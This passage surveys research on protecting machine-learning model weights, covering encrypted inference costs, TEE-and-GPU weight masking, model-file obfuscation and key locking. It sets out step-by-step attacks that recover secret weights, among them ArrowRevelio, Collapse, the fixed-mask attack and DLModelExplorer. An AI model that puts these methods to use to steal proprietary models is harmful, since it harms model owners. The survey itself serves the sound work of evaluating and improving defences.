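The client gets the stored weights in their original order and scale, not just an equivalent set, and doesn't have to search for bends or work out signs. The protocol was meant to keep the weights private, but it made them much easier to steal. In their conference slides, Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack recovered weights exactly and used 24 to 312 times fewer queries than the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues. They ran it on networks 100 times deeper and with 60 times as many weights. The number of queries depended on the number of weights, not the depth.

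Their repair, also called MUSE, attaches a secret check value to each of the client's shares in the linear layers, so the server can detect any change. Before the client can run a garbled circuit, it needs codes that the server releases only if the client's share is valid. On a small image network, MUSE took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi, the semi-honest protocol it was based on, and its preparation stage sent about 20 times as much data. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) later introduced a more efficient repair. One version is as efficient as MUSE while the network runs but needs less preparation.

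Newer systems don't necessarily include these protections. The security proofs for EncFormer and FESC assume that the client follows the protocol, so they don't cover a client that alters its shares. Systems that use only homomorphic encryption avoid this attack because the client receives nothing until the final answer. But a server that can't read a client's queries can't check them for meaningless prompts and other unusual patterns that might reveal an attempt to copy the model.

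### What encrypted inference costs in 2026

The fastest systems can now run an 8-billion-parameter language model on encrypted prompts, though far too slowly for conversation. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically divides the work among several GPUs, but its timings for Llama 3 8B cover only processing the prompt, not generating text. Yu and colleagues timed the parts of one block, which took 3.02 seconds on a GPU, and multiplied by 32 to estimate the time to generate each token. FESC ran a Mamba model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens as a transformer does.

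| Model and task | Hardware | Time | Basis | Data encrypted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, generating one token (64-token prompt, 512 tokens in total) | one A100 | 1.61 minutes | estimated | user's | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, processing a 128-token prompt | one RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 seconds | measured | user's | You and colleagues |
| Same | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds | measured | user's | You and colleagues |
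| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | one H100 | 15.0 seconds | measured | user's | You and colleagues |
| Same | eight H100s | 4.94 seconds | measured | user's | You and colleagues |
| 12-layer Mamba model, 2,048 tokens | one A100 | 77.3 minutes | measured | user's | Zhu and colleagues |
| Same | four A100s | 36.0 minutes | measured | user's | Zhu and colleagues |

At 1.61 minutes per token, a 300-token answer would take about eight hours. Without encryption, an A100 needs at least 8 milliseconds per token, because it must read about 16 gigabytes of weights from memory at 2 terabytes per second. Encryption therefore makes generation roughly 10,000 times slower. This is within the range of 100 to 100,000 times that *FHECore* (Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues, 2026) gives for even simple functions. Protected hardware, by comparison, usually slows a language model by less than 10%.

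Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster, however. THOR, an earlier system, had a reported running time of 602 seconds for BERT-Base on an A100. You et al. ran the same encrypted algorithm on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds. Adding GPUs helps less, since eight ran the Llama prompt only about four times as fast as one.

Memory is another constraint. Before a server can multiply a plain weight by encrypted data, it has to convert the weight to the encryption scheme's format. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this conversion can make a 16-bit weight about 110 times larger, and that the converted weights for BERT-Base with 2,048 tokens take up more than 700 gigabytes. An unencrypted BERT-Base takes up about 0.2 gigabytes.

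Every system in the table leaves the weights readable to the server. If the weights were encrypted too, each would take up twice as much space as a converted plain weight, because a CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials instead of one. From the second layer on, the server would also have to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted activations, and each such multiplication needs an extra step, key switching, that multiplying by a plain weight does not. Generating each token with an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights are encrypted should therefore take longer than 1.61 minutes on the same hardware.

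## Masking weights before sending them to an untrusted processor

A much faster way to run a secret model on someone else's device is to split the work between a small TEE and a GPU that the attacker can read. The GPU does nearly all the multiplication using disguised weights. The TEE stores the secret used to disguise them and removes the effect of the disguise from each result. Researchers have proposed many such designs for phones and ordinary computers, which may have a small TEE but rarely have a protected GPU. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 broke several of the best-known designs, mostly by comparing the disguised weights with the public model that the owner had fine-tuned to make the secret one.

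### How the TEE corrects the GPU's result

In papers on these designs, X is a row containing a layer's inputs, and W is a matrix of its weights with one column per neuron. The GPU calculates XW. In the two-neuron network, the columns of W are (2, −1) and (1, 3), so for the input (1, 1), XW is (1, 4). The TEE then adds the biases and applies the ReLU.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that seven published designs all disguise W with the same four operations.

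| Disguise | Formula | Columns the GPU gets | GPU's result for (1, 1) | TEE's correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permute the columns | WΠ | (1, 3) and (2, −1) | (4, 1) | swap the two numbers |
| Scale the columns | WD | (4, −2) and (5, 15) | (2, 20) | divide by 2 and by 5 |
| Add a sparse mask | W + S | (2, −1) and (8, 3) | (1, 11) | subtract (0, 7) |
| Add a low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | (5, 5) and (2, 5) | (10, 7) | subtract (9, 3) |

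Π is a matrix that reorders the columns, and D multiplies each column by its own secret number. S is zero almost everywhere. A and B each have only a few columns, and the number of columns in each is the mask's rank.

In the last row of the table, the rank is one. A is the single column (1, 2) and B is (3, 1), so the TEE adds 3 × (1, 2) to the first neuron's weights and 1 × (1, 2) to the second's. To correct for this, the TEE multiplies the input by A, which gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, and then multiplies B by 3, which gives (9, 3). It subtracts this from the GPU's result, (10, 7), to get (1, 4).

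This saves the TEE a lot of work. The "up" matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 neurons, so the GPU does 58.7 million multiplications per token. With a rank-one mask, the TEE does only 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 multiplications.

A mask R made entirely of independent random numbers would hide the weights far better, because for any guess at W, some R would produce the numbers that the GPU holds. But the TEE would then have to calculate XR and subtract it. R is as large as W and has no structure that would speed this up, so calculating XR takes 58.7 million multiplications, as many as calculating XW directly. The mask has to be simple to save work, and the attacks below all exploit that simplicity.

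The TEE should also disguise the activations it sends to the GPU, because an attacker could otherwise use them to solve for the weights by ordinary algebra.

### Matching columns to a public model

Permuting and scaling leave the direction of each column unchanged. This is a serious weakness if the owner fine-tuned the secret model from a public one, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly.

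Suppose the public model's columns are (2.1, −1) and (1, 2.9), and the GPU holds (5, 15) and (4, −2), which are the secret columns after scaling and swapping. The attacker compares columns by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two columns point the same way. The cosine similarity of (5, 15) is 0.9999 with the second public column and −0.12 with the first, so (5, 15) must belong to the second neuron. The attacker can then estimate the original weights by shrinking (5, 15) to the length of the second public column, which gives about (0.97, 2.91). The true weights are (1, 3), so the copy is slightly too short, but its direction is exactly right and includes the change made by fine-tuning.

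Wang and colleagues introduced this attack, called ArrowMatch, in 2025. They used the secret model's answers to queries to adjust the lengths. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that Wang and colleagues showed that five widely used defences preserved the directions.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which replaces each column w with pw + qv and then shuffles the columns. The numbers p and q differ from column to column, but v is the same for the whole matrix. It is a secret sum of the matrix's own columns, such as (2, −1) + (1, 3) = (3, 2). With p = 1 for both neurons, q = 3 for the first and q = 2 for the second, the disguised columns are (11, 5) and (7, 7). Both are closer in direction to the second public column than to the first, so ArrowMatch can't tell them apart.

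### Why ArrowCloak failed

Wang and colleagues argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem whose difficulty many modern ciphers rely on. Solving LWE means finding secret numbers from a set of linear equations. Each equation has known random coefficients and a small random error, and its total wraps around at a fixed value. Without the wrap-around, least squares would usually find the secrets.

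Liu and colleagues found that the argument doesn't work. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE, but Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak's own equation to look like LWE. The rewritten equation also no longer holds once the numbers are rounded, because its two sides end up on different scales. And LWE requires the coefficients and errors to be independent, but here both depend on the secret weights.

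A scheme can be secure even if the proof offered for it is wrong. But Liu and colleagues also broke ArrowCloak in practice, with an attack they call ArrowRevelio:

1. The attacker finds the direction of v. Because v is a sum of many columns, it is much longer than any one of them, and nearly every disguised column contains some multiple of it. After subtracting the average column, a singular value decomposition shows v as by far the strongest direction in the matrix.
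2. They remove that direction from both the disguised columns and the public ones. A column with 768 numbers still has 767 independent directions left for comparison.
3. They pair the disguised columns with the public ones, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.
4. For each pair, they use least squares to estimate p and the amount of v in the disguised column. Subtracting the v part and dividing by p gives the secret weights, approximately.

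The attack estimated the direction of v to within 0.032 degrees on three models. Across six combinations of model and task, it put at least 99.92% of the columns in the right place. The three copied classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. Copies of two image generators reproduced the main subject of each picture but not all the details.

ArrowRevelio needs only the public model and one disguised copy of the weights. It doesn't query the secret model or use training data, and it took about 12 seconds on BERT-Base.

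The obvious fix is to use more than one mask direction. Liu and colleagues tried this on a BERT-Base model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Mask rank | Columns matched correctly | Copy agrees with original | TEE's arithmetic, compared with running every protected layer itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
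| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The attack fails to produce a useful copy only at rank 512, where the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU. Even then, the attacker knows which column is which, but can't recover the part of each column that lies in the mask's 512 directions. The least-squares step can't separate that part from the mask and in effect fills it in from the public model. An attacker with some labelled data could train the copy further, but these tests didn't include that.

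### Collapse, an attack on all four disguises

A month after ArrowRevelio, Zhou and colleagues published a more general attack called Collapse. They first proved that any efficient combination of the four disguises, in any order and with repeats, can be written as (W + S + L)DΠ, where L is a low-rank mask. An attack on this form therefore covers every such combination.

Collapse exploits a precaution used in several designs, in which the TEE periodically changes its secrets so that an attacker can't study one mask for long. Each change gives the attacker another masked copy of the same weights, and comparing the copies makes the masking easier to remove.

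The attacker first works out which columns in two copies belong to the same neuron. They take 32 columns from each copy and count how many of the 64 are linearly independent. If each copy has its own rank-two mask and both sets come from the same 32 neurons, the count is 36, with 32 from the neurons and 2 from each mask. If one neuron differs, the count is 37. The attacker can match all the columns in the two copies by swapping columns in and out and watching the count.

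Next, the attacker finds the mask directions. Two groups of columns from different neurons share only these directions, so the attacker calculates where the spaces spanned by the two groups overlap. With four copies lined up in this way, they can subtract the low-rank mask. They then match the columns to the public model, as ArrowMatch does, and look for weights that differ unusually from the public ones. The sparse mask probably changed these weights, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, they train the copy on at most 1% as many labelled examples as the owner used.

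Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on ten combinations of model and classification task. The largest model was Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion weights). The last two rows of the table give reference points for attackers with the same labelled examples. The "black-box" attacker starts from the public model without seeing the disguised weights, and the "white-box" attacker starts from the owner's actual weights.

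| Defence | Disguise | Average accuracy of the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NNSplitter | sparse mask | 90.5% |
| LoRO | low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | scaling | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | permutation | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | low-rank mask, scaling and permutation | 90.3% |
| All four disguises together | | 90.0% |
| Black-box reference | | 62.5% |
| White-box reference | | 91.1% |

The copies are surrogates, but their quality comes from undoing the disguises, not from the final training. In three runs on BERT-Base with all four disguises applied, the attack lined up every column correctly, recovered the low-rank mask almost perfectly and found over 99% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed.

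The black-box reference looks suspiciously weak, though. Its accuracy on the film-review task ranged from 51% to 70%, when guessing would get about 50%. Better training of the black-box reference might have narrowed the gap between it and the copies, but the copies would still have been within about one percentage point of the white-box reference. The accuracy figures come from a single run of each test.

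Zhou and colleagues then proposed a stronger disguise. Each column the GPU sees is a mixture of two secret columns, and the TEE mixes the rows as well, so no column keeps its original direction. Undoing the mixing still takes little computation. In their prototype, one BERT-Base block took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's arithmetic took less than 1% of that time, and moving data and correcting results took nearly all the rest. The prototype was written in Python, and a better implementation should be faster.

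Against the new disguise, Collapse's copies averaged 62.2% on nine of the ten combinations, about the same as the black-box reference. This is weak evidence of security, because Zhou and colleagues used Collapse unchanged, and it relies on the column directions that the new disguise removes. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop. Zhou and colleagues leave adapted attacks to future work and claim no formal guarantee.

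### Masks drawn from a small fixed set

TransLinkGuard also has a weakness that doesn't involve public models. It shuffles the weights, so the TEE also has to shuffle the activations that the GPU multiplies by them. If the TEE shuffled them without hiding their values, an attacker could compare the activations before and after and work out the secret order. The TEE therefore adds a random mask m to the activations before shuffling them. The GPU multiplies the masked, shuffled activations by the shuffled weights, and the TEE then subtracts m times the weight matrix to remove the mask's contribution.

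Calculating that contribution for a new random mask takes as much work as the multiplication that the TEE gave to the GPU. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, timed Llama 3 8B on an Intel SGX processor. With new masks, the model took 187 seconds to produce the first token after a 128-token prompt. A common shortcut is to prepare a few masks, typically ten, and their contributions when the program starts, and to make each later mask by adding random multiples of the prepared ones. With this shortcut, the first token took 3.6 seconds.

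Masks made in this way look random but aren't random enough. In the simplest case, the TEE has only one stored mask, (1, 2, 4), and uses a different multiple of it each time. The attacker can recover the secret order as follows:

1. They make the TEE process the activations (0, 0, 0), so the output is the shuffled mask alone. Suppose it is (6, 12, 3). Every shuffled mask must then be a multiple of (2, 4, 1).
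2. They make the TEE process (1, 0, 0) and get (10, 20, 6). This is a multiple of (2, 4, 1) with an extra 1 somewhere.
3. They try removing the 1 from each position. Only (10, 20, 5) is a multiple of (2, 4, 1), so the shuffle moves the first activation to the third place.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other activations.

With ten stored masks, the shuffled masks always lie in the same ten-dimensional space. The attacker needs at least ten all-zero inputs to learn that space, then one input per activation to learn the order, which lets them put the GPU's weights back in place. Saini and colleagues timed the attack using a single processor thread.

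| Model | Activations to put in order | Queries | Time for one layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

The time grows roughly with the square of the number of activations. At these rates, the 32 layers of the 8B model would take about 3.3 hours, and the 126 layers of the 405B model about nine days. Each layer also has a second, shorter shuffle, which would add to both times. Unlike Collapse, this attack recovers the stored weights exactly. The copy of Llama 3 8B scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

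Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard with ten stored masks, not a commercial product. Their attack also requires the TEE to process inputs the attacker chooses, so passive observation is not enough. They assume that someone who controls the GPU can alter the data it returns to the TEE.

A TEE could try to detect such interference by mixing in test inputs whose correct answers it already knows. Soter and TSQP both do this, but Soter builds its tests from ten fixed ones, which creates the same weakness. An attacker can record two separate batches of traffic and calculate which directions they have in common. Because the users' data differs between the batches, the shared directions come only from the tests. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

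Storing more masks only delays the attacker. A TEE with 128 megabytes of memory can store about 56 masks per layer of Llama 3 8B, and the attack time grows only in proportion to the number of masks. Using a random selection of the stored masks each time doesn't help either, because every mask still lies in the same space. A device could prepare new masks while idle and use each one only once, but every token would then require more than two seconds of preparation.

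### Keeping only some layers in the TEE

An owner can run a few layers entirely in the TEE and leave the rest on the GPU in plain form, which avoids the need to disguise weights. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes one such design, DarkneTZ, which keeps the layers its designers consider most sensitive in the TEE. The attacker can copy the exposed layers and train replacements for the missing ones, as in the partial power attacks described earlier. Saini and colleagues also object that keeping layers in the TEE makes poor use of the GPU.

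Small TEEs can't hold much of a language model. One block of Llama 3 8B takes up about 436 megabytes at two bytes per weight. According to Saini and colleagues, TrustZone, the TEE in many phones, has 16 to 64 megabytes of protected memory, and SGX on personal computers has about 128 megabytes.

NNSplitter hides individual weights instead of layers. It replaces about 0.002% of them (about 2,200 of the 110 million in BERT-Base) and keeps the originals in the TEE. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an attacker who used the exposed weights without repairing them reached an average accuracy of 39.6%, worse than the 62.5% of the black-box reference. But an attacker who can find the altered weights has almost the whole model, and Collapse brought the accuracy back to 90.5%. Zheng and colleagues describe a way to find the altered weights without a public model. Trained weights sorted by size form a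 smooth curve, and the replacements stand out as clusters. The attacker can then retrain just those weights.

Another design, eNNclave, puts only public layers on the GPU and trains a few private layers that stay in the TEE. No secret weights leave the TEE, so attacks that undo masking don't apply. However, the attacker can also run the public layers and so knows the inputs to the private ones. The attacker then only has to copy a shallow network with known inputs. If the private part is a single linear layer and the device returns raw outputs, the attacker can solve for its weights with ordinary algebra. The owner also can't adapt the public layers to the task, which may make the model less accurate.

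### Models trained from scratch

How much these attacks threaten a model with no public ancestor depends on what each of them needs.

| Attack | Public base model needed? | What else the attacker needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArrowMatch | yes | answers from the secret model | surrogate |
| ArrowRevelio | yes | nothing | approximate weights |
| Collapse | yes | labelled examples, and several disguised copies if there is a low-rank mask | surrogate |
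| Fixed-mask attack | no | control over what the TEE masks | exact weights |

Hiding which public model the owner used gives little protection, because an attacker can try every public model with the right layer sizes and see which one produces clear matches. Liu and colleagues scored candidates by how much better each column's best match was than its second-best. The true base of a GPT-2 model scored 0.80, and an independently trained model of the same shape scored 0.01.

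When ArrowRevelio used that independent model as its reference, as an attacker with no related model would have to, it put only 0.09% of the columns in the right place. Random guessing would do about as well. The copy's accuracy was 51.8% on a two-way task. None of the three matching attacks, as published, would therefore work on a model trained from scratch.

Some of the disguises would still be weak. A sparse mask leaves nearly every weight readable and in its original position, whatever the model's history. Scaling without shuffling leaves one unknown number per neuron. For the "up" matrix in Llama 3 8B, that is 14,336 numbers instead of 58.7 million, and an attacker could probably estimate them by training on the model's answers. The first two stages of Collapse compare disguised copies only with one another, so even if no public model existed, they would remove a low-rank mask that the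 TEE keeps changing.

The attacker would then have the columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales, and none of these attacks can recover their order without a related public model. The secret order is therefore the most useful of the four disguises for a model trained from scratch. However, the fixed-mask attack recovers this order, so an owner who relies on keeping it secret can't protect it by reusing a small set of masks.

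## Obfuscating model files, code and key weights

A developer whose app has to run on phones without a usable TEE can still make its model harder to steal by obfuscating the model file and the code that runs it. Obfuscation defeats the standard tools for copying models, but it is much weaker against an attacker who watches the program while it runs.

### Disguising a model file

Many Android apps run their models with TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), an open-source library for phones. A TFLite file lists each layer's type, size, connections and weights in a documented format. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, described a tool that makes five changes to this file and compiles a modified library to run the result:

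- It gives every layer a random name. One convolutional layer might become "Tozwyu", and the next one gets a different name.
- It moves the weights out of the file and into the library's compiled code.
- It lists false output sizes for the layers.
- It adds false connections between layers, which the library ignores.
- It adds extra layers that don't affect the result.

Zhou and colleagues tried five existing tools on ten models. Three convert TFLite files into other formats, one reads the file's contents directly, and one, Smart App Attack, searches the internet for a public model that resembles the target. Before obfuscation, the converters worked on nine or ten of the models, the file reader on all ten and Smart App Attack on eight. After obfuscation, none of the tools worked on any model. Any one of the obfuscation changes stopped the converters and the file reader, but stopping Smart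 App Attack completely required combining changes.

The obfuscated models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals, took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. The apps would grow by 3 to 60 megabytes, mostly because the library needs separate code for every renamed layer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme*, measured a much larger average slowdown of 61% across six other networks, so the slowdown may depend heavily on the model and the implementation.

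Nobody had designed these five tools to attack obfuscated models. Zhou and colleagues expected that an attacker would have to reverse-engineer the compiled library, which would take a lot of manual work.

### Reading the weights from the running library

A year later, much of the same team automated the job. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, built an attack called DLModelExplorer, which relies on dynamic instrumentation, meaning that it inserts its own instructions into a program while the program runs. It works in four steps:

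1. It runs the model on made-up inputs and notes which function in the library handles each layer. The random names don't prevent this, because the library itself uses them to find the right function.
2. It inserts code at the point where each function loads its weights, and saves them. TFLite's source code is public, so the attacker knows what to look for.
3. It makes each layer in turn copy its input straight to its output. If the model's output stays the same, the layer is false.
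4. It works out what the remaining layers do. For layers with weights, the sizes of the inputs, weights and outputs are enough. For others, such as softmax, it feeds the recorded input to a list of known operations until one gives the recorded output.

On the same ten models, the attack recovered 98.76% of the weights to within 0.0001 and distinguished real layers from false ones with 99.89% accuracy. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

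### Solving for weights that never appear in memory

A developer could respond by spreading the weights through the code so that no readable copy ever exists. But the code still has to compute each layer's outputs from its inputs. An attacker who records both can solve for the weights with the linear equations described earlier, as Jiang and colleagues did with activations from a simulated chip's test port. DLModelExplorer didn't need these equations because it could read the weights directly.

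The attacker can easily collect the equations. A 3 × 3 convolutional layer with 64 input channels has 577 unknowns for each output channel, counting the bias. If the output measures 56 × 56, one picture supplies 3,136 equations for each channel. Neighbouring patches are often similar and give nearly redundant equations, so the attacker might need several pictures, but not thousands.

For this to work, the attacker must be able to run the program on varied inputs, find where one layer ends and the next begins, and read the numbers accurately. Someone who owns the phone can usually do the first. Added layers make the boundaries harder to find, though the attacker can use the copying test to remove the ones that do nothing. TFLite often combines a convolution with the ReLU after it, so the attacker needs more inputs. Combining several layers that have weights is a bigger obstacle because the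 equations are no longer linear, and the attacker then has to find the intermediate results in the function's working memory.

The argument also depends on the program computing each layer's original outputs, but only the final output must be right. One layer can produce altered values if a later layer cancels the alteration.

DynaMO, the defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed against their own attack, does this by scaling one layer's outputs and reversing the scaling in a later layer. It repeats this for many randomly chosen pairs of layers. Some of the added layers also do part of the reversal, so the copying test no longer exposes them.

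DynaMO reduced the share of weights that DLModelExplorer recovered to 52.52%, and the attack identified only 0.5% of the added layers. Song and colleagues later measured a similar share, 51.60%, on their six networks.

These percentages make the defence look stronger than it is, because a weight counts as recovered only if it matches the original. A thief who copied every layer as it ran, including the added ones, would still have an equivalent network, apart from tiny rounding errors. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, the thief might also be able to recover the exact weights, since each altered layer has only one unknown scale, which the thief could estimate by comparing the copy with the public model.

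### Decompiling a compiled network

Some developers use a compiler such as TVM to turn the network into a stand-alone program instead of shipping a model file. Each layer, sometimes together with a simple step such as ReLU, becomes a function in machine code. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested two decompilers that reconstruct the layers from such programs. DnD examines the code without running it and recognises each kind of layer by its pattern of loops. BTD runs each function on random numbers, records the instructions and works out a formula for one output.

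Suppose BTD finds this formula:

out0 = in0 × w0 + in1 × w1 + in3 × w2 + in4 × w3

The function multiplies four inputs, in two pairs of neighbours, by four weights. The jump from in1 to in3 suggests that each row of the picture has three numbers, so this is a convolution with a 2 × 2 kernel. The function also receives the memory address of its weights, so an attacker who knows the layout can read them there.

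Zhong and colleagues compiled three image networks and three that process text or protein sequences. They counted a function as recovered if the decompiler found its layer type and dimensions, so the figures below don't measure recovery of the weights. Fusor, OLLVM and Tigress are general-purpose obfuscators for ordinary software. Zhong and colleagues designed NeuroShield to defend neural networks.

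| Protection | DnD, image networks | BTD, image networks | BTD, sequence networks | Running time, compared with no protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | 1 |
| Fusor | 82 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | 1.0–1.1 times |
| OLLVM | 0 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | 1.8–7.1 times |
| Tigress | 0 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 440 of 464 | 194–633 times |
| NeuroShield | 0 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 201 of 426 | 1.1–1.4 times |

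OLLVM and Tigress scramble the apparent order of a program's operations, which defeats DnD. BTD avoids the problem by running the program and discarding every instruction that doesn't contribute to the output. A network normally performs the same operations whatever its input, so one run on random numbers reveals them all. Tigress stopped BTD on 24 functions only because its recordings of the runs exceeded the researchers' limit of one terabyte.

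NeuroShield merges several layers into one function, so it leaves fewer functions to recover. It also adds false layers that run only when a chosen activation leaves its usual range. For example, if an activation stayed between 1.5 and 2.5 on the training data, the program might run a false layer whenever that activation falls below 1.5. Random inputs often trigger these false layers, so BTD records the wrong calculation. NeuroShield also reorders the arithmetic so that BTD has to record more instructions before any output is complete.

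Genuine inputs sometimes trigger the false layers too. This happened with 4% of the test inputs for the protein network, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.0%. The other five networks lost less than half a percentage point.

Zhong and colleagues had improved BTD to handle general-purpose obfuscators, but they still gave it random inputs when testing NeuroShield. They argue that an attacker rarely knows what valid inputs look like, because users often prepare the data or run the first layers elsewhere. This is less convincing for a phone app, because the attacker can take a photograph with the app and record the numbers it passes to the network. Those numbers would almost never trigger a false layer, so only the merging would offer much protection. In tests with merging alone, BTD recovered 4 of 33 functions in the image networks and 265 of 426 in the others. To do better, an attacker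 would need to split the merged functions, which Zhong and colleagues describe as a well-known hard problem.

### Locking a model by altering a few weights

An owner can also leave the file readable but change a few important weights so that the network doesn't work until someone uses a secret to restore them. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, but it needs special hardware because it keeps the secret in a TEE.

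The secret is small because NNSplitter alters only weights that start out almost equal, so a single value can approximate them all. In one VGG-11 image network, it chose 876 weights between −0.0008 and −0.0006. The TEE stores their positions and one replacement value, −0.0007. A separate network learns by trial and error which parts of the model matter most, and NNSplitter then adjusts the chosen weights to do as much damage as possible. It keeps the new values within the model's normal range so they don't stand out.

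| Network and task | Weights | Weights altered | Original accuracy | Locked accuracy | Restored accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | 28.1 million | 313 | 93.73% | 10.00% | 93.73% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 28.2 million | 876 | 92.39% | 10.78% | 92.39% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 11.2 million | 275 | 93.07% | 10.00% | 93.07% |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.3 million | 447 | 74.29% | 1.00% | 74.28% |

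The locked networks do no better than guessing. This effect depends on which weights are altered, since altering 876 randomly chosen weights in the second network lowered its accuracy only to 91.42%.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the locked networks. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-11 on 10% of its training pictures raised its accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%. They also tried limiting the largest weights, in case those were the altered ones, but accuracy stayed below 50% on the networks they tested. Spreading the changes across layers was important for this resistance, since fine-tuning largely undid the damage when they altered only the first or last layer.

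An attacker who can compare the locked weights with a public base model can do much better, as the Collapse attack described earlier showed.

Recording the running program could expose the altered weights even without a public model, if the TEE returns its corrected results to ordinary memory without disguising them. Suppose the owner changes the second neuron's weight on v from 3 to −3. For the input (1, 1), the ordinary processor calculates a pre-activation of −3, and the TEE corrects it to 3, a difference of 6. The difference is still 6 for (2, 1), but 12 for (1, 2). The error is therefore 6 times v, so the true weight on v is 6 higher than the stored one.

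### Locking a model with a key

KeyObf, by Song and colleagues, replaces the TEE with a password-like key. It scales layers in pairs, as DynaMO does, but leaves part of the correction out of the app. If the correction is 4, for instance, the app might contain 0.2, and an encrypted file issued to each customer would contain 20. The library won't run without the customer's key. If an attacker disables that check, the model's outputs are still useless because the factor of 20 is missing.

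The attack gets harder as more factors are missing. Song and colleagues gave an attacker 100 labelled pictures and up to 2,000 guesses to unlock a ResNet-56 image network. With one factor missing, the attacker succeeded in 53 guesses by trying evenly spaced values. With ten missing, a more sophisticated search succeeded in all three trials. With 88 or more missing, every trial failed, and with 352 the average accuracy was 1.9%.

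This search used only the network's overall error after each guess. An attacker who had extracted the rest of the weights could instead calculate gradients and adjust all the missing factors together, as in ordinary training. The tests didn't include this attack.

They also did not include a paying customer who reads the factors from memory. The library must decrypt the factors before running the model, so a customer with an instrumentation tool should be able to save them and share an unlocked copy. Song and colleagues assume that authorised customers don't share their keys and only analyse the files passively. They leave to later work the problem of better protecting the factors during use. KeyObf may stop someone who finds a copy of the app but has no key, but it offers little protection against a dishonest customer.

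### What the extra work buys

Obfuscation stops casual copying. Someone who unpacks an app can't just drop its model file into another app or convert it with a free tool. They need to know how to instrument a program, or find someone who does. A small developer's model may not be worth that effort.

Obfuscation can also make a skilled attack much slower. BTD took 38 minutes to analyse the three image networks without protection, almost 11 hours when they were obfuscated with OLLVM and nearly a week with Tigress. But the attacker faces this delay only once, while under Tigress the network would run at least 194 times slower every time a customer used it. The delay also protects the owner only until the first successful theft, because the thief can then publish the extracted model for others to use.

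## What provable obfuscation can and cannot hide

None of the obfuscation tools described so far comes with a proof that an attacker can't undo it. Cryptographers have proved that the strongest kind of provable obfuscation can't exist for all programs. They have designed a weaker kind, but it is far too slow for a useful neural network and may not hide the weights.

### The ideal and why it fails

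Ideally, someone who holds an obfuscated program would learn nothing from its code that they couldn't learn by running it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues call such a program a virtual black box in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 paper. It must compute the same function as the original and be at most polynomially larger. If an efficient attacker can answer a yes/no question by reading the obfuscated code, there must also be an efficient way to answer it almost as reliably by only sending inputs to the program and reading the outputs.

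Barak and colleagues use a pair of programs to prove that no obfuscator achieves this for every program. The first, C, contains a secret password and a secret reply, each, say, 128 bits long. It returns the reply if its input is the password, and zero otherwise. The second, D, takes a program as input, runs it on the password, and returns 1 if the output is the secret reply.

An attacker who has obfuscated copies of C and D can give C's code to D and get a 1 without understanding either program. If C were instead a program that always returns zero, D would return 0. An attacker who can only send queries has no code to give to D, so they can't tell these two cases apart unless they guess the password, which has a chance of 1 in 2^128 per attempt. Obfuscating the code more thoroughly doesn't help, because the result must still be a program that D can run.

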